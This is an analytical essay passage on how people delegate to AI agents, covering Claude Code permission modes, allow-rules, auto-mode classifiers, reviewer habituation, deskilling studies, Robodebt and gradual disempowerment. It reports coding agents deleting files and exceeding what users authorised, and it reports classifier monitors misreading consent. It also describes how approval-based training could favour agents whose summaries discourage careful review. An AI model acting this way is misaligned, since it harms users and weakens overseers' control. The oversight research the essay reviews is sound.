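|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| 74% | 6.8% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 45% |

The middle row uses a rough figure from the two-day switch to Bing, where about 74% of the people who wanted to go back had done so after two months. Those people knew what had changed and how to change it back.

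Opting out was harder for Microsoft's subscribers because the Classic plan appeared only to people who had started to cancel. Those who preferred Classic but would pay A$159 rather than lose Word and Excel were unlikely to see it. The number of people who moved to Classic would therefore mostly measure how many were prepared to cancel. For the button in WhatsApp, *s* is zero, so the opt-out rate would be zero however many people disliked the button.

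A high opt-out rate is more informative than a low one. People rarely go to the trouble of opting out of something they want, so the rate is a minimum for the share of users who objected.

Google may be in the best position to test whether people want its smart features in Workspace or just keep the default, because the features start switched off in only some countries. If similar shares of users in both groups of countries eventually had them on, Google could fairly say that people had what they wanted. A large gap would mean that many users were keeping whichever setting they were given. Countries also differ in their attitudes to privacy, so the best comparison would be between new users within one country, some starting with the features on and others with them off.

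## How users widen the permissions of AI agents

Users, like providers, give AI systems more latitude, usually in the middle of other work. The best records of this come from coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's computer, because they ask for permission often and the provider can log the answers. Most of the data are about Claude Code and come from its maker, Anthropic.

### Three ways to say yes

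A permission prompt in Claude Code's Manual mode shows the command Claude would run, with the question "Do you want to proceed?" In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the command is "npm test", which runs a project's automatic tests. The programmer can answer yes or no, or choose one of two answers that also determine what Claude may do later: yes and don't ask again for this command, or yes and switch to auto mode.

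Selecting "Don't ask again" creates an allow-rule, a standing permission for every command that fits a pattern. A rule for "npm test" covers little else, but a rule for any command that begins with "python" covers almost everything, because Claude can write and run a Python program to do nearly anything. Even a single approval can cover more than it seems to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

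Users can also change the mode, which determines who reviews actions in general. Anthropic's documentation describes several, of which four matter here.

| Mode | Who reviews a shell command before it runs |
|---|---|
| Manual | The user, unless an allow-rule covers the command |
| Accept edits | The user, except for common file commands inside the project, such as moving and deleting |
| Auto | A second AI model, called the classifier |
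| Bypass permissions | Nobody, apart from a few exceptions such as deleting the whole home folder |

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts. Most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line, so users have little information about what an agent will do when they decide how much to trust it.

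*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do to the files (some reports involved both). The reports help explain how damage happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens because people rarely report cases where an unsupervised agent worked as intended.

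### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. At the time, the product still prompted users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. This share rose gradually with experience, to over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions.

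Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the work Claude does from a user's instruction until it stops.

Anthropic concludes that users change how they oversee Claude as they gain experience. New users approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This interpretation is reasonable, since people who had simply stopped watching should interrupt less. Data from Anthropic's own staff suggest that delegating more was warranted. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3.

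The Decoder, a technology news site, interpreted the same figures less favorably, reporting that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. They leave 91% of turns uninterrupted, and those turns may contain many actions that nobody approved. If turns without prompts contain twice as many actions, interruptions per action did not increase, even though the share of interrupted turns rose from 5% to 9%.

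Many interruptions have little to do with oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If these shares are the same at every level of experience, interruptions to inform or correct Claude rose with experience from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%.

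The comparison by experience has a further weakness. The auto-approve figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approve from the start, so part of the rise may come from lighter users dropping out of the comparison. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release; a bookkeeper can't test an email to a client in the same way.

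### Rules that cover almost everything

When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would change Claude Code's default, it published more figures on how users handle permissions.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approve | 97% |
| Plans that users reject | 39% |
| Active users of the terminal version who had written an allow-rule for shell commands, June 2026 | 49.5% |
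| Users who had ever bypassed checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that start with checks bypassed | 25% |

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for individual actions as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone can't establish this, because most commands are safe and deserve approval. Stronger evidence comes from the plans Claude can present before a large task. Users reject 39% of these but only 3% of individual actions, so they are evidently willing to object. However, users often reject a plan just to get a better one, so the two rates measure somewhat different decisions.

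The allow-rules are stronger evidence that people have given up reviewing. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command. Another 43% have rules allowing languages such as Python, and Anthropic calls these rules essentially equivalent in practice. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, then about 97% of the people who had written a rule had one that could let nearly anything through.

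The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. With half of users still without a rule, that could mean that 2% of them add one each week and nobody ever removes one. It could also mean that 4% add one each week while 2% of those who have a rule remove it. By the formula for acceptance and reversal used earlier for delegation, everyone ends up with a rule in the first case and about 67% do in the second. New users also keep joining and probably have fewer rules, so the habit may be spreading faster among existing users than the total suggests.

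### Whether approving becomes a habit

Habituation means that a person responds less strongly to something they encounter repeatedly. It would explain why programmers approve almost everything, but they might also do so because the agent rarely does anything wrong.

Independent evidence comes from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Proposed changes to a project are called pull requests, and a person usually reviews them before accepting them. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's record to 36.8% in the second. Grouping all the reviews into tenths by the reviewer's experience shows a larger rise, from 27.9% to 42.4%. Comments on the code fell by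 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

The reviewers had not become more lenient in general. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. Agents' pull requests did not get smaller either. Yu and colleagues therefore favour habituation as the explanation, and point out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most.

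That last pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. All of the agents received updates during 2025, and if their code improved, reviewers would have had less to criticize, so approvals would have risen and comments fallen. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality and acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved. The change also varied among reviewers, with about half becoming more approving and 28% becoming less so.

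Programmers say they decide what to let agents do partly by judgement and partly for convenience. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use coding agents and surveyed another 115. Participants said that whether they granted a permission depended on the action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. Time pressure also affected how closely they looked. The researchers advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue.

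### One dangerous command among routine ones

A seeded test can distinguish trust in a reliable agent from inattention, because it measures what people do when the agent is wrong. Anthropic commissioned one with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor hired for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated check used in auto mode.

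The published totals are enough to work out how often the two agreed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the check would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the check blocked alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This drop is consistent with habituation, but each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who approved quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Habituation within the session also can't explain most of the failures, because 83% of testers missed the command even early on. Any habituation behind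 those early misses would have happened before the study began.

It is uncertain how well the 13.6% figure applies to ordinary users. Anthropic commissioned the study and used it to justify a change to its own product. The testers worked in a test environment, where deleting a database would have done them no harm. A programmer has more reason to be careful with her own project and knows which files matter. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. The rate for programmers at work could be well above 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times as high to match the check.

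### From an option to the default

When auto mode launched in March 2026, Anthropic explained that users had to enable it with a typed command or a switch in the settings. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* the same day. The change affected users differently depending on their earlier settings.

| User's situation in August | What Anthropic did |
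|---|---|
| Had never set a starting mode | Showed a notice and started new sessions in auto mode |
| Had set a different starting mode | Left it in place, but might ask once whether to switch to auto mode |
| Belonged to a team whose administrator had set the mode | Changed nothing |
| Used an Enterprise plan or reached Claude through a cloud provider | Left auto mode optional, with plans to make it the default within about a month |

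Anthropic therefore put the question only to people who had already made a choice. Those who had never touched the setting got a notice instead. Vonk (2026) had moved all his work to auto mode in June, knowing what it did. In August he wrote in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default "also applies to everyone who never thought about it".

The exceptions have since narrowed. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code now starts in auto mode on every plan and provider when run in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law still start in Manual mode. In late October, the company extended the default to most Claude apps, including the bookkeeper's. Administrators of Enterprise accounts were to get an email before the change applied to their staff.

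### Safer, but within whose limits?

Anthropic argues that human review had already failed, so replacing it made users safer. The opposing view is that the company's default removed the last routine decision people still made about their agents.

The evidence on dangerous commands supports Anthropic. Besides the tester experiment, Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

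This comparison is observational. Users chose their own modes, and those who chose auto mode may have given Claude safer work. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so if auto mode sessions were more than 2.6 times as likely to be flagged, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall. Manual mode also skips prompts for actions covered by allow-rules, so some of the harmful actions in "manual" sessions may never have produced a prompt.

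Auto mode is stricter than Manual mode for users who have set very broad rules, such as permission for all Python commands. Auto mode sets those rules aside and sends the commands to the classifier. When the user returns to Manual mode, the rules apply again and the commands run without review.

Making auto mode the default did the least for the users who would have benefited most from it. A quarter of sessions started with every check bypassed, and auto mode would have given those users more protection. But a saved setting or a typed instruction to bypass checks overrides the default, so these sessions could continue as before unless the user accepted the offer to switch. Anthropic automatically moved only the users who had left Manual mode in place.

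Some of these users may have been reviewing actions carefully. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* said auto mode was meant for people who would otherwise skip permissions, and for tasks where careful approval isn't worth the effort. It called switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. At the time, auto mode's check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since improved the check.

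In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger of an action but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

The tester experiment can't answer that second question, because it used commands that anybody should refuse. Users reject about 3% of prompts, or about three a day for someone who answers a hundred. Some of those refusals presumably stop harmless actions that the user doesn't want. An automated check for harm will let many of these actions through, and Anthropic's figures don't show how many.

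Auto mode still leaves some decisions to the user. Users can write rules that force a prompt for particular commands, and Claude Code goes back to asking after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A user can also tell Claude not to push code (publish it to a shared repository), and the classifier will block attempts to do so. But the classifier finds that instruction by rereading the conversation each time, and Anthropic's documentation warns that the instruction can disappear when a long conversation is shortened to save space. The user can therefore lose the limit without changing any setting.

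Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. In February, Anthropic found that Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and described such pauses as an important kind of oversight. If Claude pauses less often, users will have to notice more often for themselves when it needs direction.

Users had been loosening permissions gradually before Anthropic changed the default in a single decision in August. In its case for the change, Anthropic cited users' approval of nearly every prompt and the growing share of users with an allow-rule for shell commands. But by its own figures, 38% of users had never bypassed checks or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands. Those of them who had not set a starting mode got the new default because of other users' choices.

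### Supervising agents outside programming

People without a technical background may review an agent's actions better than the testers did, at least for a short time. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or publicly announcing that the user was travelling, went beyond those tasks. Each participant worked under one of three systems.

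| System | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participant, so the 53.9% is also a result of human decisions. The first two figures are both about four times the testers' 13.6%. The participants saw at most 18 plain-language prompts in a session of about 11 minutes, while the testers were working on code and some had already answered more than 50 prompts. Any of these differences could explain the gap, but the result is evidence that people can review an agent's actions to some extent.

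The group that wrote its own rules let through the most unrequested actions. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some may have wanted those actions. All 31 who were asked whether the agent could call the airport to confirm a flight agreed, and many people would welcome such a call. But the other groups faced the same seven actions and let far fewer through. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the assignment wasn't fully random. Participants felt about equally in control under all three systems, so their sense of control did not show which system let more actions through.

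Watching an agent work is harder than answering its questions, because the person has to notice that something needs a decision. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes already ticked to share personal data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's web agent, Operator, on eight others by watching recordings. Letting the video play counted as approving what the agent did, and skipping ahead counted as objecting.

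Supervised tasks went better overall than tasks people did alone. Participants avoided ten of the 16 designs more often when supervising and two less often, while nobody fell for the other four in either condition. Much of the improvement came from the agent. When Operator was tested without supervision, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. In the supervised tasks, participants avoided the 11 about 98% of the time on average, but the five only 54% of the time. That was still better than the 33% for participants facing those five without the agent, though each rate comes from only about 11 people. Some of the success also came from abandoning the task.

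Supervisors tended to look only at what the agent was acting on, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. One participant said that because the agent had already clicked on one product, "I did not even see other ones". Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of the tasks they did alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The interviews are better evidence of tunnelling than these percentages. Several participants described overlooking everything outside the agent's path, and 13 said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. A supervisor who sees only the agent's path can stop a visible mistake but may never learn that there was a better option.

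In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users rated the more serious kinds of agent failure as harder to notice. The study also collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent departing from what its user expected. In 276 of these the agent took a consequential step without asking, and in 81 it asked when it should have carried on. These counts don't show how common each problem is, because how often people posted about a failure was unrelated to how often the 73 users, a separate group, said they had met it.

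This weakens a safeguard that warranted delegation depends on. A user is supposed to tighten an agent's permissions when it proves unreliable, but she can respond only to failures she notices. If the bookkeeper doesn't notice that her assistant sent a client's file to the wrong person, she won't tighten its permissions in response.

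## Whether small losses become hard to undo and add up

The bookkeeper can turn her approval questions back on in a few seconds, but taking back the work is harder. If her assistant has written to late payers for two years, she may have forgotten which clients respond better to a phone call, and clients used to a reply within minutes will notice when it takes a day.

### What going back costs

Suppose the assistant costs her $40 a month more in mistakes than it saves her, and she always expects to stay in business for another two years. Going back is then worth up to $960 to her. After one month of delegation, going back might cost $200 in time and trouble, so she should do it. After two years it might cost $1,500, so keeping the assistant is the sensible choice, although she would never have agreed at the start to lose $40 a month. In the earlier model of acceptance and reversal, a rising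 cost like this lowers the reversal rate, so more people end up delegating.

Besides losing skill, she may not be able to move what she has built around the assistant, such as its notes on each client and the rules she has added, to another program.

Organisations may also struggle to take work back from an AI system because they no longer employ anyone who can do it. Imagine an office where one clerk writes five kinds of letter. If the office gives one kind to an AI system and regrets it, the clerk can take it back in an afternoon. Once the system writes all five, the office has no reason to keep the clerk. Taking back even one kind then means hiring and training someone, although each step was easy to undo when the office took it.

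Competition can make going back expensive even for someone who has kept her skills and staff. The table gives invented annual profits for a bookkeeping practice with one rival.

| | The rival checks every message | The rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| The practice checks every message | $60,000 | $45,000 |
| The practice delegates | $65,000 | $50,000 |

The practice earns $5,000 more by delegating, whatever its rival does. If both delegate, competition lowers their fees and each earns $50,000, which is $10,000 less than if both had kept checking. If only one practice goes back to checking, its earnings fall to $45,000. Both owners might prefer the old arrangement, but they would need an agreement or a rule to restore it. This assumes that clients won't pay extra for messages a person has checked.

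*Gradual Disempowerment* points out that delegation can become harder to reverse even before it happens, because people who expect AI to take over a task have less reason to learn it, and employers have less reason to train them.

Being hard to go back matters when the system fails, or when someone has to judge its work and no longer knows how to do it. It isn't always a problem. For example, few accountants would want to return to paper ledgers, even though most would find it hard.

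### Whether supervising wears down the supervisor

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more an automated system does, the less its operators practice and the less they know about what is happening, so they are less prepared to step in when it matters most.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans and actions faster than its user can follow, so she starts to approve them without much thought and loses track of what it is doing. Her skill at the task also fades because she rarely does it herself. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train on users' approvals as a sign of success, a tired user's quick approval counts as much as a careful one, so training could favour agents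 whose confident, easily skimmed summaries make careful review less likely.

The argument combines losses that differ in how easily people recover from them. A user who has stopped paying attention may recover after a break, but one who has forgotten how to do the work needs practice. Only the loss of skill makes going back much harder. The feedback loop could make either loss worse, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk they have not measured.

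They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. This is a reason to expect slow adaptation, but it doesn't establish that skill keeps declining. Researchers would have to measure what people can do without the AI to establish that.

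### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known measurement comes from medicine. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The clinics then turned the AI on or off depending on the date of the examination, so the same doctors still examined some patients without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared these unassisted examinations with those from the three months before the AI was introduced.

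The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The effect remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

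The clinics' caseload changed as well as their use of AI. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have found less. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits.

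Other details of the results support this caution. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. That difference could be chance. But such systems have raised detection by about 8 percentage points in trials, so if lost skill were the only change, the AI should have made up for at least some of it. A busier schedule or a different mix of patients could lower detection whether the AI was on or off. About two-thirds of the drop also came from the five women among the 19 doctors. Their detection rate had been unusually high before, so some of their fall may be a return to normal. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per examination did not change.

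Lack of practice is also an unlikely cause, because the doctors still did nearly half of the later examinations without AI. If the AI did cause the drop, the doctors had more likely come to rely on it and searched less carefully when it was off. That would still be a loss of control, but it might reverse soon after they stopped using the AI.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors perform after AI is taken away. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it, and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

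| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced doctors' apparent lasting improvement is mostly due to doctors with low detection rates doing few examinations in the last phase. Comparing each doctor's own rates in the two phases shows almost no change overall. Of the 13 doctors, six got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

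This result is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish one. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish drop. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, which may be where the Polish doctors' detection fell. And the AI had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors regain any lost skill once the AI is gone. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline after clinics introduced AI, though doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

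### Learning to program with AI

Even the less experienced doctors in the colonoscopy studies had done at least 100 examinations before working with the AI, so they already had some skill to lose. Experiments on programming test whether people learn a skill at all if AI is available from the start.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Finding errors is the skill a person needs most when checking an AI's work. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time.

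How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who asked it for explanations or asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% or more, while those who mostly let it write or repair the code averaged less than 40%. But participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions.

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found a similar gap among 55 first-year computing students. Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on three programming tasks, compared with 69% for students who could only search the web. When both groups were then questioned about the tasks, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the others 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%. The two groups forgot at about the same rate, so the difference arose during the work. Some questions were about details of the students' own solutions, and people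 remember less about code they didn't write. The test therefore measured whether students understood what they had handed in more than it measured their general ability to program.

Longer studies are less discouraging. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies from 2023 to 2025 with 1,069 school and university students. Overall, AI had no significant effect on exam results (g = 0.14, where g is a version of d adjusted for small samples). AI improved results a lot when students could also use it in the exam (g = 0.76), but its effect was close to zero when they could not (g = −0.06, 95% confidence interval −0.36 to 0.24).

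These results are compatible with the two experiments. Many of the pooled studies lasted for weeks and included teaching, so students had more time to learn what the AI had let them skip than they would in a single session with a deadline. The interval also includes modest harm, but not an average effect as large as Shen and Tamkin found (d = 0.74). On this evidence, AI can get in the way of learning, but it doesn't do so in every course.

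Observational studies suggest that the effect of AI assistance on skill depends on the person. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more like AI-assisted work improved more slowly, except those who had qualified for elite contests. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved about 11% fewer puzzles per minute on their own than people who had not. Those who asked may have done so because they were weaker to begin with. They also did better with the AI than they later did alone, so good results with an assistant are a poor guide to how well someone could take over from it.

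The evidence that AI keeps people from learning skills is stronger than the evidence that it takes away skills they already have. The bookkeeper would probably write adequate letters again after some practice. An apprentice who joined her last year and has only ever approved the assistant's letters might not be able to. The apprentice hasn't lost any control she once had, so a study that tracked only individual users over time would find no erosion in either of them. But when the bookkeeper retires, nobody in the practice will be able to do the work without the assistant.

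### Checks that someone decided to remove

Organisations can also suddenly lose the ability to check a system when someone in charge decides to remove the checks. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented case. It used fixed rules rather than AI, but it replaced human judgement on a large scale.

Welfare staff had long compared the income people reported with tax records and investigated mismatches themselves. Under a measure in the 2015 federal budget, the government automated much of this work. When people did not supply payslips or other evidence, the system spread their annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the result. Because benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, someone with irregular work could owe nothing and still receive a demand for money. At its height, the scheme sent about 20,000 notices a week, roughly the number of cases staff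 had previously handled in a year.

Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that calculating debts this way was not consistent with the law, according to the Royal Commission's 2023 report. Many recipients were complaining publicly by early 2017, but the government kept the scheme going until November 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaged income was unlawful. It later repaid or cancelled debts for more than 400,000 people.

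This case fits a single decision much better than gradual erosion. Ministers and officials removed the checks by policy, and the people who received the notices had not accepted a series of small steps. Lost skill had little to do with why the scheme lasted. The government had already counted the expected savings in its budget, so stopping meant giving up money as well as admitting a mistake. Reversing a decision can therefore be expensive from the first day, and visible harm may not lead to a reversal if the people harmed have no power to order one.

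The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its job cuts much more quickly. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to handle customer calls. The staff's union disputed the bank's claim that the bot had reduced the number of calls, and said that managers were offering overtime to keep up. In August the bank apologised, accepted that it still needed the jobs and let the staff keep them. They had not yet left, so the bank did not have to recruit or train anyone to take the work back, as it might have had to a year later.

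Both organisations made a decision on a particular date, but the bank's took weeks to reverse and the welfare agency's took years. Two cases can't establish why, but one plausible reason is that the bank's staff could see the problem from the inside and had a union to press their case, while welfare recipients had to challenge their debts one at a time.

### From individual users to whole societies

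*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) makes the largest claim about small losses adding up. It argues that people could lose influence over their economies, governments and cultures even if no AI system tries to take power and every system does what its owner asks.

The argument starts from the premise that these institutions serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on people. People steer institutions deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions can't work without them. Businesses need workers, whose wages then pay for what businesses sell. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even harmful ideologies have had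 to leave enough people alive and willing to spread them.

AI then removes the need for human participation. If it can do most work more cheaply than people, companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't, and states face similar pressure from rival states. Wages then fall as a share of income, and people have less money to influence what the economy produces. A government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens' consent. AI systems could also come to produce and select much of what people read and watch, so ideas could spread without benefiting their human audience.

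The losses also reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Attempts to repair one loss can make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects people from poverty, but it also makes them depend on the state for their living when the state no longer relies on their taxes.

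The evidence about individual users supports only a small part of this argument.

| Step | What the evidence about users adds | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Nothing direct | This need matters a great deal, alongside votes and laws |
| AI removes the need | People do hand over tasks and loosen permissions, though many refuse steps that they notice | AI can do most work better or more cheaply, and employers replace people instead of giving them other work |
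| Institutions then serve people less | Nothing direct | Votes, laws and property can't make up for the lost bargaining power |
| Losses in the economy, state and culture reinforce each other | Nothing direct | People use new influence to weaken others' position more often than to protect it |
| People can't recover their influence | Some evidence that learners don't acquire skills they would need | No crisis, reform or new technology gives people their influence back |

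The evidence does not establish even the second step. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) distinguishes asking an AI for information from acting on its answer with little independent checking. It notes that most studies measure whether people use AI for advice or say they would, so it remains unclear how many people let AI make important decisions for them.

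The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* also doesn't depend on users losing control of their own assistants. An employer can replace a clerk with an AI system that the employer controls perfectly. The clerk then loses her income and bargaining power without changing any AI system's permissions. Evidence about whether users delegate sensibly therefore can't refute the argument and can support it only a little.

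Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe another way in which choices that are good for each person can add up to a bad result. In experiments, people who used AI each produced better or more original work, but their work became more alike. Each person might be happy with their own work and still prefer that everyone's ideas did not come from the same few systems.

### Objections to the larger argument

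One objection is that people will still own the AI systems. Shareholders can dismiss managers, and governments can shut down data centres, so power would move from some people to others but remain with humans. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for their owners to oversee, and that owners who insist on overseeing them will lose to competitors who don't. This reply depends on strong competition, because a government or company without serious rivals could keep control without falling behind.

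The objection is also only partly reassuring, because most people own little capital and would lose influence whether or not it is correct. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. They rated centralisation of power among the five most severe. On average, they put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years at more than 10%, even with practical safeguards. These are opinions, but they suggest that many experts would not be reassured if a few people remained in charge.

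Another objection is that people reverse changes that harm them. Most of the people paid to switch to Bing went back to Google within two months, about half of Oregon's savers refused an increase in their contributions, and the Australian government eventually abandoned Robodebt. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also cite research in which people stopped using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues answer that there may be nothing obvious to react to, since the economy could grow and public services improve while people's influence declined. They add that people may have lost the means to change course by the time they do react.

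Reversal works when people notice a harm while it is still practical to undo, as the bank's staff did. The search-engine users and savers could each go back by changing one of their own settings, without anyone else's agreement. Restoring influence over an economy, however, would require many people to act together. Societies have done that before, as with labour laws and the vote. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons why it could become harder, but no evidence that it already has.

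Some people would say that delegation gives them more control, because they care about results. A patient wants her doctor to find the adenoma and may not mind whether the doctor or the software saw it first. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI than without it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that AI can give people expert help they could not otherwise afford. All these people have gained some control under the broader definition, which is the ability to achieve one's goals.

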